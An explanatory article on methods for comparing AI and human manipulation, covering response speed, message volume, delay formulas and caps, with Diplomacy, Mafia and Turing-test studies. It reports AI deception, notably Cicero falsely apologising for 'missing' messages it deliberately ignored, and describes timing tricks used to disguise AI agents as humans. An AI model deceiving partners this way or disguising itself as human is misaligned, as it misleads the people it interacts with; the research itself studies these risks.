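# Speed, volume, stamina, memory and preparation in comparisons of AI and human manipulation

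## What a comparison of AI and human manipulation is meant to measure

Comparisons of AI and human manipulation are experiments in which a language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) and a person each try to change what other people believe or do, and researchers score how far each succeeds. Some take place in games that reward bluffing and alliances, and others in text chats about a policy or a charity. The models now often outperform people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI persuaders changed people's political attitudes more than elite competitive debaters did, and raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did.

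A result like that may not reflect skill at persuasion. A model can also answer within a second, write at great length and carry on without tiring, and each of these could raise its score without any such skill.

In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly work against the rest, and everybody argues about who they are. An observer could not tell from a win, or even a long run of wins, whether the winner was a much better persuader or a much faster typist. Suppose two players have equal judgement, so that at the same moment in the same game they would accuse the same person in the same words, but one types five times as fast and sends twenty messages where the other sends four. If each message independently has a one-in-ten chance of winning over a wavering voter, at least one of four messages succeeds about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), and at least one of twenty succeeds about 88% of the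 time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The slower player would need a 41% chance per message to do as well.

The independence assumption is generous, since people get sick of chatter. In 21 games that mixed human players with one AI agent, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky found in *Time to Talk* (2025) that groups tended to vote out whoever had talked the most that round. (Suspicion may cause some of the talking, because a suspected player has more to answer.) Being able to write five times as much helps only a player with the judgement to know when to stop.

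*Manipulation skill* is the ability to choose what to say, to whom and when, so that others believe or do what the speaker wants, including by deception. A *non-strategic advantage* is anything that raises a player's score without improving their choice of what to say, such as speed, volume, stamina, recall or extra preparation. The *persuader* is the party trying to change someone's mind or choice, and the *persuadee* is the target.

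The philosophers Stanley and Williamson (2017) make a similar distinction for skill in general. In *Skill*, they exclude strength and speed because a very strong man may win a boxing match despite boxing badly. They also deny that stamina is a skill. On their account, skill is a disposition to know, at the moment of acting, what the action requires. In conversation, that includes knowing when to speak and when to listen.

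Some researchers use "manipulation" more narrowly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to persuasion that works by bypassing a person's reasoning, with deception as a special case. Manipulation in this sense matters morally, but it is hard to measure separately from other persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because honest argument and manipulative cues may both have contributed to the change.

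### The games and the conversations

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each run a European power just before the First World War. Players try to capture supply centres, the regions that count towards victory. They start out roughly balanced, so they need allies to make much progress. Each turn, they negotiate and then submit orders for their armies and fleets, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

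Mafia, also known as Werewolf, is the usual hidden-role game. A few players belong to the mafia and know who the other members are. The other players, called bystanders, know only their own role. Each day everyone talks and votes to remove one player, and each night the mafia choose a bystander to eliminate. The bystanders win by removing every mafia member, and the mafia win once the bystanders no longer outnumber them.

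In Hackenburg and colleagues' main design, a person rates their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, chats by text with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rates the stance again. The score is how much higher agreement ends up, in percentage points (pp), than among people who chatted about something neutral.

### What the scores count

Counting wins is the crudest way to compare AI and human manipulation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games between people and Cicero, the Diplomacy program that Meta introduced in 2022, and Cicero won 20. They also measured persuasion directly. Before players began talking, each human wrote down a plan of moves, and the software logged Cicero's. A suggestion counted as successful if the player who received it then made the suggested move and had not already planned it. Human players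 succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade humans.

Cicero, the side that nearly always won, was therefore about half as persuasive per attempt. About one in five of the successes flagged by the detector behind those figures were false, but the gap is wide. Cicero's strength was tactical. When copies of Cicero played one another, starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the best form of messaging added 0.2, with a margin of error that included zero.

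Votes in Mafia seem closer to a measure of persuasion, since each one records a player's belief about who is lying. But the votes also depend on the other players. A clumsy liar can survive because someone else drew suspicion, or win because a partner lied well.

When recipients rarely spot lies, the number of undetected lies mostly reflects the number told, and a player who sends more messages can tell more lies. In the Diplomacy games, human players marked 45 of their messages to other humans as lies, and the recipients caught five.

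Volume can also affect the measure when the AI and human transcripts differ in length. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compares 35 games of Mafia played by GPT-4o agents with transcripts of 28 games played by humans. Another model, GPT-4-Turbo, tried to name the two mafia in each game. Averaged over transcripts cut off at successive days, it got at least one right in 52.3% of the AI cases and 58.6% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people do. But the average AI game had 269 messages of 110 words, or roughly 29,500 words in total, while the average human game had 73 messages of 6 words, or roughly 430.

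Kao and colleagues considered whether the transcripts were simply too long for the detector, but rejected the idea because its accuracy rose as it saw more days of play. This argument seems weaker than it first appears, because each extra day also brings a new vote and a new night victim, who cannot be mafia, so the detector got better clues along with more words. Apart from length, every player in the AI games was the same model, so a mafia agent only had to blend in with copies of itself. The AI games also had slightly more players on average, which accounts for about 2.5 points of the 6.3-point gap, going by the rates for random guessing. The experiment shows that one kind of transcript was harder to read than another, but not why.

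Attitude shift is the cleanest of the usual measures, because participants are paired at random and everyone answers on the same scale. But it still reflects everything the persuader did in those 14 minutes, including how much text got across. Studies also differ in what they measure. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between models and humans (0.02 standard deviations). The pooled outcomes included support for a policy, readers' ratings of how effective a message was, and whether people complied. Seven of the twelve estimates came from single fixed messages, where replying quickly gives no advantage. The search ended in May 2025 and nine of the estimates concern GPT-3 or GPT-4 models, so the null result is weak evidence about current systems.

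### Seven dimensions of fairness

Complaints about uneven contests are older than language models. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov objected that people need rest and that IBM should have let him see the machine's earlier games. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) sorts objections like these from chess, Go and video games into seven dimensions. The dimensions were meant for game-playing programs, but the advantages of an AI persuader fit them fairly easily. One of these advantages is *elicitation*, the work of drawing out the best performance, which means prompts, tools and tuning for a model, and training, practice, feedback and pay for a person.

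| Dimension | What it asks | Where an AI persuader's advantages fall |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides receive the same information in the same form? | Recall, if the model can reread the whole record and the person cannot |
| Output | Can both act in the same ways, with the same speed and precision? | Speed and volume |
| Experience | Have both spent the same time on this game and similar ones? | Elicitation through practice and tuning |
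| Knowledge | Do both have the same facts and materials that others compiled? | Elicitation through prompts and briefings |
| Compute | Do both have the same processing power? | Recall again, as storage, and some of the speed |
| Psychological | Do fear, joy and mental fatigue affect both? | Stamina |
| Common-sense | Do both know the same everyday things? | None of the five |

The table has no separate row for recall, which is awkward because memory depends partly on what a player can look at and partly on what a player can store. The last row, on common sense, is out of date. Canaan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that common sense heavily favoured humans, which was true when the programs had only ever seen one game, but a language model starts with a great deal of everyday knowledge.

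Their most useful observation is about contests between people. Sports openly regulate input and output, with weight classes and bans on certain drugs. People usually treat differences in the other dimensions as part of a player's skill. Spectators praise a human who knows more openings, calculates further ahead or holds up better under stress, but call the same advantage unfair in a machine.

This bears directly on which controls are easy to defend. Speed and volume fall under output, where human contests already have rules, so a clock or a cap on messages asks nothing of the machine that people don't ask of each other. Stamina and recall are harder. A negotiator who is still sharp at two in the morning, or who remembers an offhand remark from last week, gets credit for it among humans. An experimenter who removes these advantages from the AI is applying a stricter standard than the one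 people apply to themselves. There may be good reasons to do so, since the aim is to find out what the AI's choices of words are worth, but the reason has to come from the question and cannot come from an appeal to fairness alone. (Canaan and colleagues themselves think that complete fairness is impossible.)

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's *competence*, its underlying knowledge or ability, from its *performance*, what it does on a given occasion under particular constraints. Native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" even though they know the past tense is "swam". Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers should apply this distinction to machines, as psychologists already do with infants and chimpanzees. A baby who drops a toy may understand gravity but lack motor control. A chimpanzee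 who never speaks may lack only the right vocal tract, so researchers tried teaching one sign language. He still didn't learn the grammar, which was much stronger evidence of a limit in competence.

Firestone recommends putting human limits on machines and checking whether the difference in behaviour remains. His main example is from vision, where tiny changes to an image can make a machine mistake a cat for a dog while people notice nothing. Many took this as a sign that machines see very differently from people. But when researchers passed the machines' input through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool the machines became visible to people, and fooled them too when they saw the images only briefly. Part of what looked like a deep difference had come from the limits of the human retina. Firestone suggests the same may be true of game-playing programs, which have superhuman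 response times and a constant view of the whole map.

He worries mostly about failures that hide competence. With manipulation, the more common worry is that a success overstates it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate both errors with two students, one who cheats and passes without knowing the material and one who knows it but fails from nerves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that neither a single pass nor a single failure settles whether a current model has the capacity being tested.

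In the same persuasion contest, the AI's score may overstate its judgement because it wrote so much, while the human's score understates hers because she had time to type only two of her six good arguments. An experimenter can slow the AI down or help the human, and the two changes may produce different results.

Performance also depends on willingness. Riley (2017), in *What skill is not*, objects to Stanley and Williamson that a person can remain skilled while being firmly disposed against using her skill and against forming the knowledge it calls for. This makes skill harder to measure, because a skilled persuader who is bored will look unskilled. That is a reason to offer prizes, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, of up to £1,000. The same problem arises with models. Akbulut and colleagues tested one with 10,101 participants and found that how often it used manipulative cues did not consistently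 predict how far it changed beliefs or behaviour. How much a model tries to manipulate people should therefore be measured separately from how good it is at manipulating them.

### Whether knowledge counts as skill

A language model has been trained on more text about pensions, vaccines and immigration than any debater has read. The definitions above don't settle whether this large advantage counts as part of the model's skill.

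There is a decent case for counting a persuader's knowledge as part of its skill. People count knowledge as skill in each other, and Hackenburg and colleagues recruited debaters because they train to marshal evidence quickly. If skill is a disposition to know things, as Stanley and Williamson hold, it would be odd to exclude what a persuader knows.

Knowledge might be called a resource because it can easily stand in for ability. According to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), unlimited prior knowledge or training data can "game" any test of skill at a known task, without the general abilities a human would need to become as good. Gilbert Ryle made a related argument in 1949, recounted in the survey article *Knowledge How*, that knowing how to do something cannot be defined as knowing that certain things are true. If every intelligent act required contemplating a truth first, that contemplation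 would require an earlier one, and so on without end. Stanley and Williamson reject Ryle's conclusion, but even they say that someone with only general knowledge, and no grasp of what the current situation calls for, can hardly be skilled.

A workable test for separating resources from skill is whether a briefing sheet could supply the advantage. A sheet can state the cost of a pension reform, and a debater who reads it gains a fact but no judgement. It can't tell the debater that a particular listener is worried about her mother, and that mentioning the cost to her would therefore be a mistake. By this test, stored facts are a resource and selecting among them is a skill. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a fact that takes five minutes to find is no use in a live chat, so a measure of selection also partly measures recall.

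Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive impact, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This is a correlation across only 13 averages, but if superior knowledge explained the impact, we would expect accurate claims to predict it better, since making false claims requires no knowledge. Some of the persuasive impact that seems to come from a model's knowledge may therefore come from the number of claims it makes.

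## Response speed and time limits

The number of claims that fit into a conversation depends partly on how fast the persuader replies. *Response latency* is the time between receiving a message and sending the reply. Latency and message length determine *throughput*, the amount of text a persuader delivers per unit of time. A quick reply can also help the persuader through its timing, even when it is short.

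### How speed turns into influence

In Mafia, whoever speaks first each morning has a good chance of deciding what the others talk about. If that player asks why Dana was so quiet yesterday, Dana has to respond before she can accuse anyone. Speed matters again just before the vote, when an unanswered accusation is likely to be believed. In the last two minutes, a player who needs 40 seconds to write a defence can answer three accusations, while one who needs five seconds can answer two dozen, although doing so might look desperate.

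Diplomacy also involves private conversations. With five minutes to negotiate with six other players, a human has an average of 50 seconds for each. People type roughly 30 to 60 words per minute, so someone who typed for the whole five minutes would produce 25 to 50 words per opponent and have no time to read replies or work out moves. A program can hold all six conversations at once, and every message it sends takes up some of the recipient's five minutes.

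### Cicero and the five-minute turn

Cicero is four years old and much worse with language than current models, but its designers documented its timing unusually well. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes two main parts. A planning module predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, then chooses moves for Cicero and desired moves for its partners. A fairly small language model, trained on almost 13 million messages from online games, writes messages that fit those moves. Filters discard messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or reveal too much. Cicero replans every time it sends or receives a message.

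Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online "blitz" league with five-minute negotiation turns, which let players finish a game within two hours. Players couldn't see each other's usernames and weren't told when a game included a program. Unless someone won outright, players split the total score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held. Seven equal players would average 14.3%. Cicero averaged 25.8%, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

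The five-minute turns arguably favoured Cicero. People playing Diplomacy online tend to write at length to the players they want as allies and become curt with those they are about to attack. They do this partly because they have limited attention, which makes a long, thoughtful message a fairly reliable sign of good intentions. A program can send such messages to everyone until the moment it attacks. Five minutes is also very little time for a person to work out tactics, but the limit affects a fast planner much less. If this is right, Cicero's lead should shrink as turns get longer.

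Cicero sometimes sent messages that contradicted its own plans or made little strategic sense. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped these mistakes go unnoticed, and they add that people occasionally make similar ones. They also think longer negotiation periods would be harder for a program, because players then discuss their plans in more detail.

All 40 of Cicero's games used the same clock, so they can't show how much of its lead came from the time limit. Fast messaging probably wasn't the main factor, since Wongkamjan and colleagues later found that Cicero's strength was tactical. If the short turns inflated Cicero's score, they may have done so mostly by giving its opponents less time to think about the board, and slowing down Cicero's messages would do little about that.

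Cicero's developers had already slowed its messages down. In the supplement to the same paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain that they trained a scheduler to predict whether a human would write to a given player and how long they would wait first, because they worried that an unnatural rhythm would expose Cicero as a program. The games in the training data had no record of when turns began or ended, and the scheduler kept scheduling messages for just before the deadline or after it. So they used it only to decide whether to write. Cicero then sent the message after 15 seconds or the time it took to redo the planning and writing, whichever was longer.

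Delaying replies made Cicero's speed less obvious, but it could still hold several conversations at once. The scheduler ran separately for each of the six opponents, so waiting 15 seconds to answer Austria didn't hold up the reply to Italy, whereas a person can type only one message at a time. Brown and colleagues also had Cicero try to message every player at the start of each turn for the first quarter of the game, which gave it a good chance of speaking first.

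The five-minute turn limit also made one of Cicero's excuses more believable. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account of this by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. When Cicero planned something its partner would dislike, every honest message it could write failed the filter that checked for strategic harm, so it went silent. On the next turn it often apologised for not having seen the partner's message in time. The partner often forgave it and kept cooperating, provided that Cicero hadn't used the same excuse on them before. People do miss messages when turns last five minutes, but the apology would be much harder to believe if each turn lasted a day.

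### Clocks, turns and typing delays

The simplest control is a shared clock, which gives both sides the same number of minutes. The blitz league used one. A shared clock still favors the side that can do more in each minute.

Another control is to make the two sides alternate. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had human interrogators chat for five minutes with either a person or a program and then judge which it was. Each side could send only one message at a time. Under strict alternation, a fast writer can't send several messages while the other side types one, and a quick reply leaves the slower side more of the shared time. Alternation works for two-party chats but is poorly suited to group games, where choosing when to speak is part of the skill. For that reason, Eckhaus and colleagues built their Mafia agent to decide when to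 speak.

The third control is an artificial delay that imitates typing. Jones and Bergen wanted to stop their models from answering at superhuman speed, so they held back each message for a time given by this formula, in seconds:

delay = 1 + N(0.3, 0.03) × c + N(0.03, 0.003) × p + Γ(2.5, 0.25)

Here c is the number of characters in the reply and p is the number in the message it answers. N(0.3, 0.03) is a random draw from a bell curve centred on 0.3, so each character of the reply adds about 0.3 seconds of typing time. Each character of the previous message adds about 0.03 seconds of reading time. The last term, drawn from a skewed distribution called the gamma distribution, represents thinking time, which is usually short but sometimes long. Jones and Bergen's earlier *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) used a simpler formula, and *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025)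 used the 2024 study's formula.

Suppose the model writes a 60-character reply, about 12 words, to a message of the same length. The average delay is 1 second, plus 18 seconds for typing, 1.8 seconds for reading, and the thinking time. The formula doesn't specify whether 0.25 is the scale of the gamma distribution or its rate (the inverse of the scale). If it is the scale, thinking takes 0.6 seconds on average and the total is about 21 seconds. If it is the rate, thinking takes 10 seconds on average and the total is about 31 seconds. A reply at the study's limit of 300 characters would take over a minute and a half of a five-minute game, so long messages also leave less time for the rest of the conversation.

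Other researchers use different rules. In *Who are you?* (2026), where a model imitates a particular person in a chat, the system waits ten seconds, or as long as the model needs to write its reply if that is longer, and then displays the text at 40 words per minute. The Mafia agent waits one second per word. The same 12-word reply would arrive at quite different times under these rules:

| Study | Delay rule | Delay for a 12-word reply |
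|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | Typing, reading and thinking terms | About 21 s (31 s on the other reading of the formula) |
| *Who are you?* | 10 s or generation time, then 40 words per minute | About 28 s |
| Eckhaus and colleagues | One second per word | 12 s, plus generation time |
| Brown and colleagues | 15 s or replanning time, whichever is longer | At least 15 s |

Delays described as "human speed" can therefore differ by a factor of two or more. An AI persuader that beats people under the 12-second rule might only tie with them under the 28-second one, and both studies could truthfully report that they had slowed the AI to a human pace. It would be better to record how long the human persuaders in the same experiment take to respond and match the AI's response times to theirs.

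Typing delays also don't equalize thinking time. A person spends those 18 seconds typing, while the model has finished its message before the wait begins. A model can also think while the other side types. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) models a person's response time as a fixed pause plus the length of the answer divided by typing speed. Someone who pauses for five seconds and then types 20 words at 40 words per minute gives the model 35 seconds. At 50 tokens (word fragments) per second, the model could write 1,750 tokens of private reasoning in that time and still reply at once.

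Two of the rules do copy a less obvious human limitation, which is that people sometimes reply to a conversation that has already moved on. Once the Mafia agent has started a message, nothing the other players say can change it, so its replies are sometimes out of date too. The system in *Who are you?* also holds back incoming messages while the model writes. With these limits, the gaps between the Mafia agent's messages closely resembled those of the human players, and the agent won about as often as they did.

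When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts tied with it. Because they applied both limits at once, the result doesn't show how much speed alone mattered.

### How people interpret a delay

A delay also affects how people see the persuader, which makes it an awkward control. In one laboratory experiment, people who waited two seconds for a chatbot's answers to start rated them as less thoughtful than people who waited nine or 20 seconds did. In a field study of customer service, customers who had just dealt with a confused chatbot took very fast replies from an AI-assisted human agent as a sign that they were still talking to a chatbot. Between people, though, fast replies suggest responsiveness and make the person replying more likely to be hired. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews these studies and adds a much larger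 experiment.

Researchers used a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When a model had already answered the same question, the site randomly either generated a fresh answer, which appeared on screen as the model wrote it, or showed a stored one all at once. Texts that appeared both ways won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect.

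Once the text was appearing gradually, longer waits had no detectable benefit in the vote. Chen and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points for each doubling of the wait. But each doubling of the first wait made visitors 1.3 points less likely to ask another question.

So an instant reply could hurt an AI persuader, and an experimenter who adds a delay to remove an unfair advantage might instead raise the AI's score. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because the votes compare the quality of two answers and don't record whether anybody changed their mind. The penalty for instant text also may not apply in an ordinary messaging app, where each message appears whole, whoever wrote it.

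People can also interpret slow replies in opposite ways. One of Jones and Bergen's interrogators was certain that GPT-4 was human because it had taken a while to look up Addis Ababa. Another was certain that a human witness was an AI, partly because the replies took so long.

If persuadees don't know which persuader is the AI, a typing delay partly serves to disguise it. One way to do this is to give both sides the same visible timing. Jones and Bergen started the typing indicator two to five seconds into every wait, whether or not a human witness had begun to type. They also delayed the start of the AI games to match the recent average wait for a human partner.

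### Reaction limits in video games

Researchers who build game-playing programs argued about speed limits years before anyone applied them to persuasion. OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played the fast team battle game Dota 2, beat the world champions in 2019. The game runs at 30 steps per second, but the programs acted only on every fourth step, and each action relied on slightly old information. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), this gave them a reaction time of 167 to 267 milliseconds, compared with about 250 milliseconds for people in laboratory tests.

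Adding a delay didn't end the dispute over fairness. The AI researcher Mike Cook, whose criticism Canaan and colleagues recount, pointed out that programs with a nominal 200-millisecond delay still interrupted spells and coordinated attacks in ways that looked impossible for humans. One reason is that a laboratory test asks people to respond to a single expected signal, while a player in a real game has to notice the signal among many others and decide what to do about it. The programs also received the health of every visible unit as numbers, which a human would have to click on each unit to see, and the response delay didn't slow down their reading of those numbers.

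*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) reports response times from another game, capture the flag, in which players try to "tag" opponents. Programs took an average of 258 milliseconds between first seeing an opponent and trying to tag them, and humans took 559 milliseconds, more than twice the laboratory figure.

The researchers then tested the programs at different response times. Averages of up to 375 milliseconds made no difference to their win rate, but at 448 milliseconds it fell to 85%. Even then, the programs were faster than the humans, who averaged 627 milliseconds for successful tags. Testing several speeds is more informative than setting a single limit because it shows how much of the lead depends on speed. Persuasion researchers could similarly test an AI at delays of, say, two, ten, 30 and 60 seconds.

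AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professionals in December 2018, and critics objected to its superhuman speed and precision. Professionals make more than 300 actions per minute, according to Scientific American. An analysis linked in *Did AlphaStar just click faster?* found that AlphaStar had exceeded 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time. Average speed can be misleading because such bursts can decide a battle but barely change the average for the whole game.

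AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* adds that action counts don't account for mouse accuracy, the difference between combat and other actions, or the work of moving the game's camera. DeepMind later restricted AlphaStar's reflexes before it played on public servers. In a persuasion game, an AI could likewise match the average human response time and still answer instantly in the last 20 seconds before a vote, so a limit on response speed should apply to each message rather than to the average.

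A time limit can also be unfair to the program. In *At Human Speed* (2018), programs playing Super Smash Bros. Melee and Atari games got much worse as the researchers added delay. But after the researchers redesigned them to anticipate the delay, the programs could challenge world-class Melee players while reacting at roughly human speed. Similarly, an AI persuader that loses its lead when a delay is suddenly added may just need practice with the delay.

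### When the clock picks the winner

Language models don't always reply faster than people. *Don't Wait to Reply* reports that generation time grows almost in proportion to the number of tokens a model writes. A model that reasons before answering can write thousands of tokens. In *Who are you?*, the model took about 11 seconds on average to generate a reply, longer than the ten-second pause meant to slow it down, and the total delay was about 25 seconds.

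Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Verbal Werewolf*, had to trade reasoning for speed when they built a spoken version of the game Werewolf. They dropped the separate modules that earlier systems had used to choose a strategy, because these made the systems too slow for natural conversation. They also chose DeepSeek V3 over DeepSeek R1, a model built for longer reasoning, because R1 took too long to respond. To reduce the delay further, they had the voice start speaking while the model was still writing the rest of the answer. A short time limit can therefore force developers to use a weaker AI player, just as it can force a person to send a first draft.

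In longer contests, the time limit can decide whether AI agents or people come out ahead. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two in programming contests that last for days. In the one contest where both sides' progress could be compared over time, the agents improved quickly and led early but then levelled off, while the people kept improving and the top ten eventually overtook both agents. Programming contests give frequent feedback, which a persuader rarely gets, so the same pattern may not hold for persuasion.

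Humans do not always gain the most from extra time. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), where agents write training tasks for other models, giving one agent 180 minutes instead of 45 raised its score from 0.184 to 0.541. Its best category also changed, so a 45-minute test would have been misleading about its strengths.

An AI and a human given the same deadline may not both use all the time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that finished after spending less than half of their budget for model use. One declared its project complete seven hours early, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. A human researcher might have spent those hours on revisions. Similarly, an AI might end a negotiation once it has an acceptable deal, while a person keeps pushing until the deadline. The 14-minute conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied are too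 short to show this difference. Testing for it would require running the same contest at several lengths, from a few minutes to several days.

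## Number and length of messages, and caps on them

Even when nobody is short of time, a persuader can gain by saying more. They can send more messages, write longer ones, or address more people at once. An experimenter who limits only one of these leaves the other two unrestricted.

### How volume adds up to influence

Extra messages give a persuader more attempts, an advantage the fast typist also had in the hidden-role game. They also let the persuader answer every objection, while someone with only a few messages has to work out which ones matter.

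Longer messages hold more arguments, so one of them is more likely to suit the reader. Length can also persuade by itself, at least when the reader is a language model. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to change other models' answers. Persuaders succeeded 46.3% of the time when they sent only their argument, and 65.8% when they also sent the reasoning behind it. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, the rate was still 62.3%. When they replaced it with one repeated conclusion, the rate was 70.9%. Content also mattered somewhat, because substituting another model's reasoning about the same question cut the rate to 32.4%.

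Models that judge debates seem to have the same weakness. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters wrote arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and their ratings from a GPT-4-Turbo judge rose with the word limit. The researchers had earlier let a debater revise its argument after criticism. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so it was unclear whether the revision had improved them or the extra length had helped.

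People are probably harder to impress with filler, but they do notice who talks. *Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams* found that, in human teams working online, how much someone spoke was the best predictor of whether teammates saw them as a leader. These informal leaders talked most in the first fifth of the session and didn't dominate the rest. This is weak evidence that volume causes influence, since people with good ideas also have more to say.

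Addressing several people at once helps most when the persuader needs only one of them. Suppose a Diplomacy player needs one ally and has a 10% chance of persuading each of six opponents. If the chances are independent, at least one opponent agrees 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). A player who has a 20% chance with each opponent but time to approach only two succeeds 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²).

Outside games, the persuader first has to get people to listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides political persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. In its simulations, chatbot persuasion cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. Ordinary methods were still much easier to scale at the time, because it was hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to a chatbot, which limits the benefit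 of a model's ability to hold many conversations.

### How Wongkamjan and colleagues detected persuasion

The best data on volume come from the 24 Diplomacy games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran. Each game had two to four human players and Cicero filled the remaining seats, for a total of 69 human and 99 Cicero seats. Negotiation turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league where Cicero had finished near the top. A game usually ended after 14 movement turns and took about three hours. The players came from Diplomacy forums, earned at least $70 per game and knew that some of their opponents were programs.

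The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the orders each player planned before the talk with the orders they finally gave. If Germany planned to send a fleet to the North Sea but sent it to Sweden after England suggested that move, the researchers counted a success for England. To find such suggestions in the messages, they trained a parser, a program that turns sentences into a structured form.

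In a check on a sample of around 4,800 messages, the method's precision for persuasion (the share of flagged successes that were real) was 0.81, and its recall (the share of real successes that it found) was 0.72. The method looked back only one message, so it missed persuasion that took a long discussion. This may have undercounted the humans' successes more than Cicero's, because strong human players tend to build alliances gradually and Cicero's messages were more transactional.

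Another source of error favours whoever talks more. A player may change plans for their own reasons and happen to choose a move that someone had suggested. The method counts this as persuasion, so someone who makes more suggestions will be credited with more of these coincidences.

Humans and Cicero each tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. Both succeeded less often against Cicero than against people. Humans succeeded in 8.6% of their attempts on Cicero, and Cicero succeeded in 7.0% of its attempts on other copies of itself.

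Cicero's low success rate with humans may be partly due to distrust of programs. By the end of a game, players were fairly good at identifying which opponents were Cicero. They also took 14.4% of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. Yet Cicero broke its commitments to humans about half as often as humans did, as measured by the researchers' software.

### Success per attempt, per seat and per pair

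Humans were about twice as persuasive as Cicero per attempt on a human player. But Cicero sent 20,270 messages and the humans sent 7,395, or about 205 per Cicero seat and 107 per human seat. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report how many times each side changed a human player's orders, so the estimates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Persuading human players | Cicero | Humans |
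|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to humans | 6,960 | 2,276 |
| Attempts, at 8% of messages | 557 | 182 |
| Success rate per attempt | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Estimated successes | 61 | 38 |
| Successes per seat | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Successes per pair | 0.22–0.23 | 0.25–0.29 |

Cicero's attempts to change a human's orders succeeded about half as often as human players' attempts did, but Cicero made so many more attempts that an average Cicero seat changed a human's orders about as often as an average human seat did.

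The per-seat count is a little unfair to the humans, because they had fewer humans to persuade. In a game with three humans and four copies of Cicero, each Cicero could write to three humans, while each human could write to two. The last row of the table corrects for this by dividing successes by the number of pairs of a sender and a human recipient. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't list the number of humans in each game, but the 24 games had 69 human seats in total, with two to four in each game. That gives 262 to 282 pairs with Cicero as the sender and 132 to 152 with a human as the sender. Humans lead again on this count, by between 9% and 35%.

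If Cicero is also counted as a recipient, every player has six possible targets, and the same method gives about 1.4 successes per Cicero seat and 1.1 per human seat.

These estimates are rough. If Cicero had attempted persuasion in 7.5% of its messages and humans in 8.5% of theirs, the humans would be slightly ahead per seat. Wongkamjan and colleagues also say in a footnote that humans made more attempts per game, but this doesn't fit their own counts, since 8% of Cicero's 205 messages is about 16 attempts and 8% of the humans' 107 is about nine. The data are therefore too imprecise to show that Cicero matched humans per seat to the second decimal place, but they do show that a twofold lead per attempt can shrink to almost nothing when the other side sends more messages.

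Which figure to use depends on the question. Successes per seat measure how much a program changes what people do in a game. The rate per pair shows whether a person is more likely to be talked into something by Cicero or by a human. The rate per attempt comes closest to measuring manipulation skill, but a player with time for only a few suggestions can raise it by saving them for the most promising moments.

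A cap on messages would help separate these effects. If Cicero could send only 107 messages per seat and its success rate stayed the same, its successes per seat would fall from 0.61 to about 0.32. But a player with a cap should drop its least promising suggestions first, which would raise the success rate. The size of that increase would be evidence about the player's judgement that we can't get from a game without a cap.

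Changing more orders doesn't necessarily win games, either. In the 180 games between copies of Cicero, messaging barely affected the score, and normal messages did no significantly better than random ones from old Diplomacy games. In an article from the USC Information Sciences Institute, Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, called what Cicero says over a game "garbage" and said it didn't reflect what the program was doing.

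### Where to set a cap

An experimenter can cap messaging per message, per turn, per game or per recipient. A determined player can get around any of these caps to some extent.

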